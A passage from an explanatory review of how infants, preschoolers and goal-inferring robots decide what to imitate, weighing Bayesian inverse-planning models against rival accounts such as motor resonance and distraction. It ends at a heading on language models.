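P(copy) = P(her goal includes using her head | what she did) × P(infant adopts that goal)

If infants adopt the goal 69 per cent of the time, the model predicts that 69 per cent will copy the adult when her hands are free and 16 per cent when they are occupied. That means about two infants in fourteen would copy her when her hands are occupied, and three did in the experiment. So the results fit a model in which infants infer the goal confidently but hesitate to adopt it about as well as one in which they infer it uncertainly but adopt it automatically.

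In the later experiment by Király and colleagues, every infant pressed the lamp by hand before trying anything else. An infant whose only goal was to light the lamp with its head would have had no reason to use its hand first. Király and colleagues suggest that infants had learned two subgoals, to touch the lamp and to touch it with the head, and carried out both.

The hand presses are also a problem for the explanation that Gergely, Bekkering and Király originally gave, which differs slightly from that of Baker and colleagues. Their explanation was that infants who saw that the adult's hands were free inferred that using the head must have some advantage, and copied it for that reason. But the infants had already lit the lamp with their own hands, though they might still have wanted to find out what the head was good for. Király and Gergely later criticised this explanation themselves, because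 both copying and not copying counted as evidence that infants assume people act rationally. They concluded that nothing could falsify the explanation as it stood.

People also adopt someone's goal to please or resemble them. Király and colleagues tested whether infants do this by bringing them back a week after a hands-free demonstration, with or without the demonstrator in the room. The rate of copying did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Unlike the preschoolers with the puzzle box, the infants seem to have been using what they had learned, whether or not the demonstrator was there to see it.

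### When a movement seems to have no purpose

The 2005 model allowed only goals of reaching a place, with or without a detour. But when people dance, exercise or perform rituals, the movement itself can be the goal. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about ‘irrational’ actions*, asked when observers infer such a goal. They had adults watch a cartoon character called Tim jump and slide from side to side.

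Twenty-six people saw Tim move in a scene with coloured balls and boxes, so that he appeared to be sorting the balls, and all 26 named sorting as his intention. Another 102 saw the same movements in an empty space. Of these, 49 per cent said he intended the movements themselves, and 32 per cent suggested an outside purpose, such as reaching for something above him. People who took the movements as the goal mostly expected the same pattern to continue. In a second experiment, a machine pushed Tim along the same path while he slept. None of the 30 people who watched this took the movements as his goal, compared with 14 of the 30 who saw him move by himself.

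Schachner and Carey explain this with the same Bayesian reasoning as inverse planning. Someone could move in so many ways just for the sake of moving that each gets only a small share of the group's prior probability. If the group has a prior of 0.1 and contains a thousand equally likely patterns, each pattern starts at 0.0001. A goal such as sorting balls needs only a modest prior to be more probable than that, provided it explains the movements. When no outside goal explains them, observers infer that the person moved for the sake of moving, despite the low prior.

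In a third experiment, a character moved objects to an apparent destination, and in four other versions it then moved them back, sometimes more than once. Nobody took the movements themselves as the goal in the simple version, but between 10 and 13 people out of 30 did in each of the others. That number did not rise steadily as the movements became more repetitive. Schachner and Carey take this as evidence that inefficiency matters and repetition does not. The result fits less well with the idea that evidence accumulates gradually, unless a single pointless return was already about as informative as several.

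They suggest that children may copy exact movements for the same reason, because children take the movements to be the goal. In support, they cite a study in which infants watched someone make a toy mouse hop across a table. The infants copied the hopping more often when the mouse stopped at an empty spot than when it ended up in a little house.

Király and colleagues had an adult with free hands bend towards the lamp three times and stop about two centimetres short, leaving it dark. Infants copied this less often than a head touch that lit the lamp, though they should have copied it readily if they had taken the bow as the goal. They may have thought she was trying to light the lamp and failed. Or they may have understood that she wanted to bow but not wanted to do it themselves, since making a mouse hop is fun and bowing to a dark lamp probably isn't. How often infants copy the action can't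 show which explanation is right.

### Did infants copy what matched their own posture?

Infants put their hands on the table for support when they bend down to a lamp. In the 2002 experiment, the adult with free hands did the same, but the adult holding the blanket did not. In 2011, Paulus, Hunnius, Vissers and Bekkering, who had also worked on the original study, proposed that this match explained the results. They attributed its effect to motor resonance, in which watching an action activates the observer's own motor programme for it, more strongly if the observer could perform the action in the same way. On this view, infants don't need to understand what the adult could have done instead.

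Heimann and colleagues describe three conditions that Paulus and his collaborators added to the original two. In the first, a large button held the blanket closed and the adult's hands hung free underneath. In the second, she held her hands up in the air. In the third, she rested her hands on the table with a ball in each. Infants copied most often when her hands were on the table, with or without balls.

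Inverse planning appears to make the wrong prediction in all three cases. An adult whose hands are hanging under a blanket or waving in the air could use them, so her head touch should look deliberate. If she is holding balls, her full hands should explain the head touch, although an infant might reasonably think that she could have put one down.

The same group proposed that infants also need to see a striking effect, such as a light coming on. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, replied that most of the new results had other explanations. Before the head touch, the adult whose blanket was fastened with a button had shown that she could use her hands, for example by moving her chair. But infants may have forgotten this by the time she bent down, and they may not know what a button does. If they thought she was holding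 the blanket, rational imitation would predict the low rate of copying.

This answer is reasonable when the adult's hands are hidden, but it can't explain why infants rarely copied an adult whose empty hands were raised in full view.

In a further condition, the adult with the buttoned blanket pressed the lamp by hand and nothing happened, then lit it with her head. Infants again copied less than in the hands-free condition. Buttelmann and Zmyj argue that rational imitation makes no clear prediction here, because the adult and the infant faced the same obstacle. But inverse planning predicts that an infant who wants light and has learned that hands don't work will use its head, even if it thinks the adult's only goal was to light the lamp. A better defence for Buttelmann and Zmyj is that the researchers had switched off the lamp before handing it over, so infants who pressed it by hand may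 have decided that it was broken and given up.

Heimann and colleagues also report a later experiment by Paulus's group in which the lamp was mounted so that infants could reach it with their heads without leaning on their hands. The difference in imitation between the free-hands and occupied-hands conditions disappeared. Motor resonance explains this, since infants could now make the movement in either posture. Inverse planning predicts that the difference should remain, because moving the lamp did not change whether the adult's hands were free.

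### Did the blanket distract them?

An adult tightly wrapped in a blanket looks strange, which might distract infants from what she does with her head. In *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) designed two new conditions for which this explanation and rational imitation make opposite predictions. They tested 58 infants, who got the lamp right after the adult touched it three times with her head.

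In one of the new conditions, the adult was wrapped in the blanket during the warm-up and spent several minutes playing ball with the infant without using her hands, first by kicking the ball and later with the parent's help. By the time of the head touch, the blanket was familiar to the infant, but the adult's hands were still occupied. In the other new condition, her hands were free and she put two red smiley faces on the table to draw the infant's attention.

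| What infants saw | Rational imitation predicts copying | Distraction predicts copying | Infants who copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands free | Often | Often | 10 of 14 |
| Hands holding a blanket | Seldom | Seldom | 4 of 14 |
| Hands holding a blanket that was already familiar | Seldom | Often | 11 of 15 |
| Hands free, smiley faces on the table | Often | Seldom | 8 of 15 |

The familiar-blanket result is the most damaging to inverse planning. The warm-up gave infants several minutes of evidence that the adult couldn't use her hands, yet they copied her as often as if her hands had been free. Defenders of Bayesian models ask for this kind of new data. With the invented numbers above, which roughly fit the original experiment, each infant would copy with probability 0.21, and the chance of 11 or more out of 15 infants copying would be about 1 in 50,000.

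The model could still explain the result if infants see the head touch as part of a game. They might do so because an adult who kicks a ball around for minutes rather than let go of a blanket seems to have decided not to use her hands. This explanation came after the result, so it would need its own test.

The smiley-face condition provides much weaker evidence. The rate of copying in that condition, 53 per cent, was not significantly different from the rate with free hands or occupied hands. But Beisert and colleagues found a significant trend across the three conditions when ordered from free hands to smiley faces to occupied hands.

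Distraction also explains the results of Paulus and his collaborators. Raised hands and a buttoned blanket are odd sights, but the adult had already played with the balls, so they weren't odd. Motor resonance, however, can't explain why infants copied an adult in a familiar blanket, since her hands weren't on the table.

Király and colleagues object that infants in their experiment looked at the demonstration for about the same time in every condition. Infants who later copied it had looked for 34.4 seconds on average, compared with 34.1 for those who didn't. These times show that the infants paid attention to the adult, but not which part of her they watched, so an infant could have looked only at the blanket.

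### Attempts to repeat the experiment

Two of the groups that questioned the original explanation still reproduced the original result. The table shows how many infants copied the head touch in four studies that compared an adult whose hands were free with one whose hands were holding a blanket or hidden by it.

| Study | Age | Copied, hands free | Copied, hands occupied or covered |
|---|---|---|---|
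| Gergely and colleagues | 14 months | 9 of 13 | 3 of 14 |
| Beisert and colleagues | 14 months | 10 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Király and colleagues, adult addressing the infant | 14 months | 11 of 17 | 4 of 17 |
| Heimann and colleagues | 13 to 16 months | 12 of 26 | 17 of 37 |

In the studies' pooled results, the copying rate was 60 per cent when the adult's hands were free and 34 per cent when they were occupied. But the first three studies found large differences between the two conditions, while the fourth found none.

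In the version in the table, the adult called the infant by name and made eye contact between head touches. Király and colleagues also had another 35 infants watch from about two metres away while an adult gave the same demonstration without looking at them or speaking to them. Thirteen copied the head touch, and this time infants were not significantly more likely to do so if her hands had been free. The model's equations don't account for whether the demonstrator is looking at the observer. To fit this result, the model would have to treat being addressed as a sign that the adult is teaching, which could change the prior or the chance that the infant adopts her goal.

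Heimann and colleagues found that about 46 per cent of children copied the head touch whether the adult's hands had been visible or covered, although they had expected to confirm rational imitation. They tested 30 children in a laboratory, aged nearly 17 months on average, and 33 at home or in day care, aged 13 months on average. The children waited between 10 minutes and half an hour before playing with the lamp. Only 2 of 41 children used their heads without having seen a demonstration, so those who copied the adult had evidently learned from watching her. With these numbers of children, the true difference between the conditions could be up to about 25 percentage points in either direction, but it is unlikely to be as large as the 48 points in the original experiment.

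The study may have found no difference because the adult wrapped herself in a blanket but never shivered or said she was cold. Children may not have realised that the blanket kept her from using her hands, in which case it would not have explained why she used her forehead. But the distraction account also predicts a difference, because the blanket was just as conspicuous without the shivering. Motor resonance predicts one too, because the children in the laboratory saw the adult's hands either on the table or under the blanket. The study is therefore as much of a problem for the rival explanations as for inverse planning.

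Age may also matter. Gellén and Buttelmann (2019), in *Rational imitation declines within the second year of life*, argue that the function of imitation changes as infants get older. A decline in rational imitation could help explain why the older children in the laboratory showed no difference, but not why the 13-month-olds showed none either.

The more recent *Reduced Mu Power in Response to Unusual Actions Is Context-Dependent in 1-Year-Olds* looked for the effect in the brain. Infants watched videos of adults whose hands were either free or taped to a table. The researchers recorded the infants' mu power, the strength of a brain rhythm that weakens when the motor system is active. When the adults' hands were free, mu power over the front of the infants' heads was lower after a head touch than after an ordinary hand touch. The adults never made eye contact, so one-year-olds may notice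 that a head touch is odd even when nobody addresses them, though this doesn't show that they would copy it.

### Results that the rival explanations miss

Neither motor resonance nor a distracting blanket can easily explain why infants sent a toy dog down a chimney. Whether the door was open or locked, the adult sat in the same position, moved the dog in the same way and tapped on the door to draw attention to it. Infants who had seen the door locked then saw it open just before their turn, and this change may have distracted them by making the door more attractive. Schwier and colleagues did not test this possibility, but it would have to account for why the difference between the conditions hardly appeared in the first round.

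The way infants performed the head touch is also hard to explain by motor resonance. Király and colleagues looked at the first attempts of all 28 infants who copied it. Only three touched the lamp with their foreheads, as the adult had. Ten used their mouths, four their noses and three a cheek, while eight brought their heads close to the lamp without touching it. If the adult's movement had set off the infants' own motor programme, they should have reproduced that movement more closely. Inverse planning predicts this variety if learners transfer a goal instead of a movement, because an infant trying to touch the lamp with its head could use any part of the head.

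The best evidence for inverse planning comes from a 2009 experiment by Zmyj, Daum and Aschersleben, described by Heimann and colleagues, in which an adult's hands were taped to a table. Twelve-month-olds copied the head touch less often when her hands were taped down than when they were free, whereas merely covering her hands made no difference. Taped hands are in much the same position as hands resting on the table, so the adult's posture matched the infants' own in both cases, and there was no blanket to distract them. Tape might be distracting too, but it shows much more clearly than a blanket that the adult has no choice but to use her head. Nine-month-olds treated the two demonstrations alike, although even six-month-olds look longer when an agent makes needless effort.

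## Preschoolers copying the steps that make a toy play music

Infants who watch an adult light a lamp with her forehead already know an easier way to press things. Preschoolers, however, often meet gadgets whose workings they can't guess, so a step that looks odd might be necessary. If someone knocks on a toy, stretches it and rolls it, and the toy then plays music, a child can tell that the person wanted music but not whether all three actions were necessary.

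Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues (2011), in *Children's imitation of causal action sequences*, proposed that children decide which actions to copy by combining evidence from repeated demonstrations with what they know about the demonstrator. In their example, someone wipes her hands before opening a jar of peanut butter. A child who has watched her make one sandwich might think the wiping helps to open the jar. After watching her make a few more, the child may notice that she always turns the lid but only sometimes wipes her hands.

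### Three patterns of evidence

In the first experiment, 81 children aged three to five watched an adult with a new toy, either a rubbery ball or a stuffed toy with rings and tabs. She said she hadn't played with it yet and didn't know how to make it go. She then tried five sequences of three actions, twice each, and acted pleased when the toy played music and disappointed when it didn't. The researchers were switching the music on by remote control.

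Each child saw one of three patterns. In the table, each letter stands for an action, such as squishing or shaking the toy.

| Sequence | "ABC" pattern | "BC" pattern | "C" pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | ABC, music | ABC, music | ABC, music |
| Second | DEC, no music | ADC, no music | ADC, music |
| Third | ABC, music | DBC, music | DBC, music |
| Fourth | EDC, no music | AEC, no music | AEC, music |
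| Fifth | ABC, music | EBC, music | EBC, music |

In the "ABC" pattern, the same three actions come before the music every time. In the "BC" pattern, the first action varies, so it may not matter. The "C" pattern has the same movements as the "BC" pattern, but the toy always plays, so C alone might be enough. If children in the "BC" group performed only B and C because the variety of sequences confused them, children in the "C" group should have done the same.

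The adult then handed over the toy and invited the child to make it play music. The music played as soon as the child performed C, whatever the child had done before. The researchers analysed only the actions up to that point.

### How the model infers causes

The model's candidate causes are the sequences the child has seen and the shorter sequences at the end of each. For example, ABC contributes ABC, BC and C. A hypothesis is a set of up to five candidates, any one of which will make the toy play. The likelihood of a hypothesis is 1 if it fits every outcome the child has seen, and 0 otherwise.

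Many hypotheses usually survive, and the prior decides between them. A candidate sequence a, with |a| actions, belongs to the set of causes with probability

P(a) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p) × exp(−w × (|a| − 2)))

The prior for a set is the product of P(a) for every candidate in it and 1 − P(a) for every candidate left out, rescaled so that the priors of all the sets add up to 1. A value of p below 0.5 means that the child expects few causes. A positive w means that the child expects causes to be long, perhaps because adults don't usually add useless actions.

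A last rule turns beliefs into behaviour:

P(child performs a | data) = Σ P(a | h) × P(h | data)

The sum is over the hypotheses h. Under each hypothesis, the child picks at random among the sequences that would work.

The values p = 0.1 and w = 1.4 fitted the children's choices best. They give a three-action sequence a 0.31 chance of being a cause, compared with 0.10 for two actions and 0.03 for one.

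If a child sees ABC followed by music and then DBC followed by music, the sequences that might produce the music are ABC, DBC, BC and C. The most probable hypothesis, at 0.41, is that only ABC and DBC work. The hypothesis that only BC works is second, at 0.22. A child who believes the first hypothesis could perform either sequence, so ABC and DBC each get half of the 0.41, while BC gets all of the 0.22. BC also gets a share from each hypothesis in which it is one of several sequences that work. The shares add up to 0.34 for BC, 0.28 each for ABC and DBC, and 0.09 for C. The child is therefore more likely to perform BC than any other sequence, despite never having seen it performed on its own. If DBC had produced no music, the child would have ruled out DBC, BC and C, and would have been certain that only ABC works.

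### What the children did

Of the 81 children, 25 did something the model cannot predict, such as BEC. Some seemed to be exploring, and others seemed to have made mistakes. The table shows how the other 56 divided, along with the percentages calculated from the model's equations at the fitted values. The predictions for the "C" pattern are approximate because they depend on how one counts other two-action sequences, such as DC.

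| Pattern | Three-action sequence that had worked: children | Model | BC alone: children | Model | C alone: children | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ABC" | 87% (20 of 23) | 78% | 4% (1) | 22% | 9% (2) | 0% |
| "BC" | 59% (10 of 17) | 51% | 41% (7) | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| "C" | 50% (8 of 16) | about 60% | 0% | about 10% | 50% (8) | about 30% |

Children used the pattern of outcomes. Seven children in the "BC" group performed only BC, and none did in the "C" group, although both groups had watched the same movements. A child who repeated whatever had worked would have performed three actions in every group.

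The model's predictions correlated with the children's choices at 0.93, but Buchsbaum and colleagues had chosen p and w to fit those same choices, so the model's errors are more informative. Children in the "ABC" group dropped the first action far less often than the model predicted, and children in the "C" group performed only C more often than predicted. Buchsbaum and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether individual children were unsure or were certain of different things, because each child had only one turn.

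### What a teacher adds

The adult in the first experiment was guessing, so her always performing three actions was weak evidence of how many the toy needed. In a second experiment, 27 other children saw the "BC" pattern from an adult who said that the toy was hers, that she would show them how it worked, and that some of her actions would make it play and some wouldn't.

| Demonstrator of the "BC" pattern | Three-action sequence that had worked | BC alone | Something else |
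|---|---|---|---|
| Adult who didn't know how the toy worked | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Teacher | 14 | 0 | 13 |

To explain the difference, the model adds a term for how the demonstrator chose her actions:

P(h | a, e) ∝ P(e | h, a) × P(a | h) × P(h)

Here a is the sequence and e is what the toy did. When the adult is guessing, P(a | h) is the same for every sequence and can be ignored. A teacher chooses a demonstration in proportion to how strongly it would lead the learner to the right hypothesis:

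P(teacher shows a | h) ∝ P(learner believes h | a, e)

A stripped-down example shows what this does. A child thinks it equally likely that a toy needs ABC or only BC, then sees an adult perform ABC and hears music. Suppose that an adult who knows the toy shows only sequences that work. If the toy needs all three actions, she has to show ABC. If BC is enough, she could show either, but BC on its own would give the answer away, whereas ABC would leave the child at 0.5. She therefore favours BC by 1 to 0.5, and shows ABC with probability 1/3. The probability that the toy needs all three actions is then

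(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 0.75

If the adult knew the toy but only wanted to hear the music, and picked a working sequence at random, the probability that the extra steps are needed would be 0.67. If she was guessing, it would stay at 0.5. After three demonstrations, it would be 0.96 if she was teaching, 0.89 if she only wanted music and still 0.5 if she was guessing. Copying a teacher's apparently useless steps can therefore be reasonable, because a helpful person who knew they were useless would probably have left them out.

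Buchsbaum and colleagues kept the values of p and w from the first experiment and report a correlation of 0.99 between the model's predictions and the children's choices. This correlation is a very weak test of the model because there were only two groups, and within each the percentages for three actions and for BC had to add up to 100. The model predicted 51 per cent for the adult who was guessing, so any prediction between 55 and 100 per cent for the teacher would have given a correlation of about 0.99.

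The direction of the change is more convincing than the correlation, because no child with a teacher performed BC alone. But nearly half of the children she taught did something else, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they thought every step was necessary. The comparison group also came from the first experiment, so the researchers had not randomly assigned children to the two demonstrators.

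### Adding a planner

This model is related to inverse planning but is not an example of it. An observer in inverse planning knows how the world works and infers what the person wants, whereas the child in this model knows that the person wants music and infers how the toy works. The model has no rationality parameter and no measure of the effort each action takes. It represents the adult's reluctance to waste effort only as a prior that favours long sequences, so it would make the same prediction whether the first action was a light tap or a walk across the room.

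Goodman, Baker and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Cause and Intent*, had already combined causal inference with a planner. In their model, an agent gains reward for each result it wants, loses reward for each action, and chooses actions by the same exponential rule as in inverse planning. The observer assumes the agent knows how things work, and infers both the causes and what the agent wants.

If someone does two things at once and gets the result she wanted, her choice to do both suggests that she needed both, although the result alone doesn't show this. Goodman and colleagues set the reward at 6, the cost of each action at 1 and the reliability of a cause at 0.85. If β is 1, she performs both actions with probability 0.93 when both are needed. When either one would be enough, the probability is 0.28, because the second action adds more cost than benefit.

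Fifteen adults read short stories built on this problem and divided 100 dollars in bets among five explanations. In one story, a colleague at a plant nursery pours a yellow and a blue liquid on dying flowers, which are growing again by evening. In stories like this, people bet most on both actions being necessary. They bet less on it when the story had the reader find the liquids among the colleague's supplies and pour them, and even less when the colleague drank the yellow liquid and poured only the blue one. People also bet more on both actions being necessary when they found the less likely of the two causes more plausible. Goodman and colleagues see overimitation as a possible side effect of this kind of reasoning. Young children often lack an adult's sense of which causes are plausible, so they have little to weigh against the assumption that a person who knows what she is doing wouldn't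 waste effort.

### Toddlers and capuchin monkeys

In *Children, but not capuchins, rationally integrate social and physical information*, Buchsbaum, Tecwyn and colleagues (2025) gave a similar task to 39 children aged three to five and 21 capuchin monkeys. A demonstrator performed two actions and a reward came out. The researchers varied how the demonstrator behaved and how plausible it was that the first action mattered. Both factors affected copying in both species, but comparison with several Bayesian models suggested that only the children took the demonstrator's communicative signals to mean that she was teaching.

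According to an earlier study with toddlers, *Sensitivity to Ostension is Not Sufficient for Pedagogical Reasoning by Toddlers* (Tecwyn, Seed and Buchsbaum, 2020), the preschoolers copied both actions from a teacher even when the first involved a box that wasn't connected to the one with the reward. They were less likely to copy the first action from an adult who acted deliberately but ignored them.

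Tecwyn and colleagues gave the same task to 42 toddlers aged 18 to 30 months, with stickers as the reward. One demonstrator pretended to read a clipboard and never noticed the sticker. Another watched the box and picked up the sticker but didn't look at the child, and a third called the child by name and made eye contact. The toddlers copied the first action less often when it was on a separate box, so they had some sense of cause and effect. The demonstrator's behaviour made no significant difference.

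This suggests, but doesn't establish, that children learn to reason about teaching between the ages of two and four. The toddlers included the first action only 12 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the preschoolers, so the demonstrator could have had little effect on what they did. The best-fitting model gave toddlers a prior probability of 0.93 that a single action is enough. A version in which they also recognised teaching fitted almost as well, so the study can't rule out that toddlers recognise teaching.

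### Judging whether a design was copied

Children can also use inverse planning to judge whether someone else copied. Two people might build identical objects because one copied the other, or because both had the same good reason to build the object that way. If children reason about how people plan, they should be less likely to infer copying when there is a good reason for the shared design.

*Children use inverse planning to detect social transmission in design of artifacts* (Pesowski, Quy and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 160 children aged four and five built a tool to press a button inside a box. They chose one of ten differently shaped rods and fixed it to a handle. Some children had a box with a round hole that all ten rods fitted, and the others had a box with a star-shaped hole that only the star-shaped rod fitted. A Cookie Monster puppet then turned away and built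 a tool, and always made the same one as the child. When any rod would have worked, 69 per cent of the children said the puppet had copied them, compared with 40 per cent when only one would.

If children start with a probability of 0.4 that the puppet will copy, a match with the star-shaped hole leaves that probability unchanged, because a puppet working alone would have to choose the same rod. With the round hole, a puppet choosing at random would match the child one time in ten, so a match raises the probability to 0.87. To get 0.69, one has to assume that the puppet would match the child about 30 per cent of the time without copying, perhaps because some shapes are more appealing. As with the head touch, the model predicts only the direction of the difference.

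Another experiment in the same article tested 52 children aged seven to nine, who saw pairs of toy train tracks that two puppets had built. Each track was meant to connect two houses by the quickest route. When the tracks were inefficient, 67 per cent of the children's answers were that someone had copied, compared with 33 per cent when the tracks were efficient. The children were also less likely to call the same winding track a copy when a barrier made it the shortest route. A rule that more similar designs are more likely to be copies can't explain this. *Intuitive archeology* (Schachner, Brady and colleagues, 2018) had found the same with adults, whose judgements matched a Bayesian model better than one based on similarity.

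### Why children copy steps that look useless

Derek Lyons, Andrew Young and Frank Keil proposed in 2007 that children automatically encode whatever an adult does on purpose as causally necessary, which would make overimitation a mistake about causes. As *Social Learning in the Real-World* points out, this theory predicts extremely faithful copying with little flexibility. The seven children who performed BC alone are a problem for it, because the adult had deliberately performed three actions every time. According to a milder theory, known as "copy-all, refine later", children copy everything at first and drop the useless steps with experience.

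Some evidence does favour a causal explanation. *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports overimitation in children and adults who didn't know they were in an experiment and weren't interacting with the demonstrator, so a wish to please can't easily explain it. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* argues that when an adult uses the same tool for the useful and useless steps, children may assume that the useless steps do something too.

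Other psychologists think that children often take the useless step to be part of the activity. Blowing out the candles is part of a birthday, for example, even though a wet cloth would also put out the flames. In inverse planning terms, the child infers a goal that includes the means. Children copy a useless step more often when an adult introduces the actions as a game with its own name than when the adult presents them as a way to open a box. After hearing about the game, they also tend to correct a puppet that leaves the step out. They copy less if the step would destroy someone else's valuable property, so they are not copying blindly.

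These results don't fit a model that infers only what makes a box open. Buchsbaum and colleagues' model doesn't account for steps that matter for other reasons, although they suggest that children may suspect a social purpose when an action has no visible effect. In their second experiment, children may have copied the teacher because they inferred that the toy needed three actions, or because they thought she was showing them the proper way to play with it. Both explanations predict that children won't perform BC alone.

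Asking children about the useless step is a better test of whether they believe it is necessary. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, used familiar objects that left little doubt about what caused what, but 62 per cent of the children still copied an unnecessary action at least once, and older children did so more. Children who had copied an action then rated it sillier than did children who hadn't. Performing a silly action may make it seem sillier, but children who believed the action was necessary should have rated it more sensible.

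Overimitation also continues to increase after childhood. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* cites studies in which adults copied useless tool actions more faithfully than preschoolers did. If overimitation came only from ignorance of how things work, it should fade as people learn more. A growing understanding of teaching could explain an increase between the ages of two and four, but it can't explain why older children copy actions they consider silly.

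Causal uncertainty and social motives may both contribute to copying, at different times. In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, children copied kind and unkind demonstrators equally while they knew only one way to get the reward. Once they knew a second way, they preferred to copy the kind demonstrator.

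## Robots and programs built to infer goals

It is hard to tell from children's behaviour what calculation, if any, they performed. The calculation is known for some machines, because engineers chose the candidate goals, the priors and the rule for weighing evidence. Nobody writes goal inference into a language model, so inverse planning can at most describe how one behaves. Robots and programs designed to infer goals make it easier to see which parts of the inverse planning model matter and what assumptions it needs to produce an answer.

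### Learning what one's own actions do

In *A Bayesian model of imitation in infants and robots*, Rao, Shon and Meltzoff (2007) proposed that robots learn the effects of their actions by "body babbling", or trying out movements at random, as infants seem to. The robot counts what happens after each action to estimate P(next state | state, action), which engineers call a forward model. It also learns how often each action occurs on the way to each goal.

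When the robot watches a teacher, it infers the goal by Bayes' rule:

P(goal | state, action) ∝ P(action | state, goal) × P(state | goal) × P(goal)

The full equation also includes the forward model, which has the same value for every goal and so cancels out once the action is known. The forward model matters when the robot chooses its own actions. The likelihood here comes from experience of which actions usually go with which goals, whereas inverse planning derives it by assuming that the teacher plans efficiently.

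Rao and colleagues tested goal inference in a simulated maze with 400 squares and three possible goals. The imitator had learned from one or two trips to each goal, then watched a new trip of 85 steps. When the probabilities were averaged over several steps at a time, the correct goal was the most probable at every point except the first. That goal had the highest prior probability, which helped. Tests on real robots were still under way.

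Chung, Friesen and colleagues (2015) developed the idea further in *A Bayesian Developmental Approach to Robotic Goal-Based Imitation Learning*, using simulated infants and a robot arm. Both rely on the assumption that other people's actions have the same effects as their own, which Meltzoff calls the "like me" hypothesis.

Chung and colleagues used simulated infants to repeat an experiment on gaze following. If an adult in a blindfold turns towards an object, 12-month-olds turn to look at it too, although the adult can't see it. Most infants stopped doing this after wearing an opaque blindfold themselves, but not after wearing one with a window. The researchers trained 60 simulated infants on how head movements bring targets into view, and taught 20 of them that no head movement does so through a blindfold. The simulated infants' results followed the same pattern as the real infants' results.

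The blindfold works like the closed road in the café example. To an observer who knows what a blindfold does, the adult's head turn is equally probable whatever the goal, so it doesn't favor any particular goal. The match in the size of the effect is less impressive than the match in its direction, because Chung and colleagues gave each simulated infant only 15 training examples, to represent inexperience, and report that the simulated infants performed almost perfectly with more.

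What learners notice may also change. *Modeling the development of infant imitation using inverse reinforcement learning* (2018) simulated an infant who interprets someone's reaching through a set of features that changes with age. The simulation reproduced a U-shaped curve seen in real infants, whose imitation gets worse for a time before it improves.

### Moving a toy pear

The robot arm had to move a toy pear, a lemon and a miniature broiled chicken to the left or right of a table, or off it. It could either push a toy or pick it up and place it. It first tried each action ten times from each starting position, then watched a person move the toys. It inferred the person's goal from where the toy started and ended:

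P(goal | start, end) ∝ P(goal) × Σ P(end | start, action) × P(action | start, goal)

The robot sums over its own actions, so it doesn't need to know how the person moved the toy. It gave the highest probability to the correct goal for all 12 combinations of toy and movement. It then chose the action most likely to achieve that goal, or asked for help if its chance of success was below 50 per cent.

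Chung and colleagues used the probabilities the robot had learned, rather than counts of the arm's actual successes, to predict how often this would succeed. If a person picked up the pear and placed it somewhere, a robot that copied the movement would succeed 23 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for one that pursued the goal in its own way. Averaged over all the toys and both kinds of demonstration, the predicted rates were 56 per cent for copying the movement and 72 per cent for pursuing the goal, or 75 per cent if the robot could ask for help.

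The task leaves out the hardest part of deciding what to copy. Every candidate goal specifies only an end state, so the robot can't consider whether the person wanted to push the pear for the sake of pushing it. A robot like this would never copy an adult's use of her forehead to light a lamp. It also has no measure of effort and considers only one action at a time, so it couldn't recognise a detour.

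### Copying by comparing costs

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *Rational imitation for robots*, built a robot that does copy detours, but without priors or a posterior. Their cost-difference model starts by assuming that the demonstrator only wanted to reach the end point. The robot plans its own route there, taking into account any obstacles the demonstrator faced, and compares the costs:

ΔE = |E(observed route) − E(planned route)| × S

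E is the estimated energy a route takes, and S is a weight for how noticeable the action is. Vanderelst and Winfield fixed S at 1 in their experiments. If ΔE is below a threshold, the robot heads for the end point in its own way. Otherwise it adds the midpoint of the observed route as a subgoal and plans again. It keeps adding points until the planned route takes about as much energy as the observed one, then pursues the same subgoals itself.

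Researchers tested the model on two small humanoid robots, using path length as a proxy for energy. The imitator's behavior matched the pattern of rational imitation. When the demonstrator took a detour across an empty floor, the imitator took one too. When the demonstrator took the same path because obstacles blocked the direct route, the imitator, whose own route was clear, went straight to the goal.

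Because ΔE doesn't depend on whether the observed route is more or less efficient than the planned one, the robot can also learn better methods. In a second experiment, the imitator couldn't use part of its map and so took a roundabout route. After watching another robot go straight to the goal, it adopted the shorter route.

Vanderelst and Winfield suggest that infants copy an action that looks wasteful because they may have misjudged how efficient it is, and trying it is a way to find out. This would explain why infants who copy the head touch usually press the lamp by hand as well, since doing both lets them compare. But the model explains why infants copy less when the adult's hands are occupied only if the infants would have planned a head touch themselves in her position, and few infants use their heads without a demonstration.

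The model shows that the basic difference between free and occupied hands doesn't require Bayes' rule. It does seem to require planning from the demonstrator's position, which both models include. The two models can even make identical decisions after a single demonstration. For example, suppose the walker's goal of reaching café B by the scenic left road has a prior of 0.05, and β is 0.5. After one left turn, that goal is more probable than not if the detour takes more than 5.8 extra units of effort. A robot with an effort threshold of 5.8 would copy the same detours.

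Repeating a choice changes the Bayesian observer's inference but not the robot's. After two identical detours, the Bayesian observer needs a cost difference of only 2.4 units to infer the scenic goal, whereas ΔE is the same however many times the walker turns left. The left road to café B costs 4 extra units, so the Bayesian observer would infer the scenic goal after the second turn and the robot never would. If the two roads were equally long and the walker took the left one five times, ΔE would be zero, but the Bayesian observer's probability for the scenic goal would rise from 0.05 to 0.63.

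The adults' increase in confidence with each of the mouse's detours is therefore better evidence for Bayesian inference than the infants' behavior in the lamp experiments, which did not compare one head touch with several. Vanderelst and Winfield could make their robot sensitive to repetition by lowering its threshold after each demonstration, but that would amount to adding a rule for accumulating evidence.

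### Proposing goals with a language model

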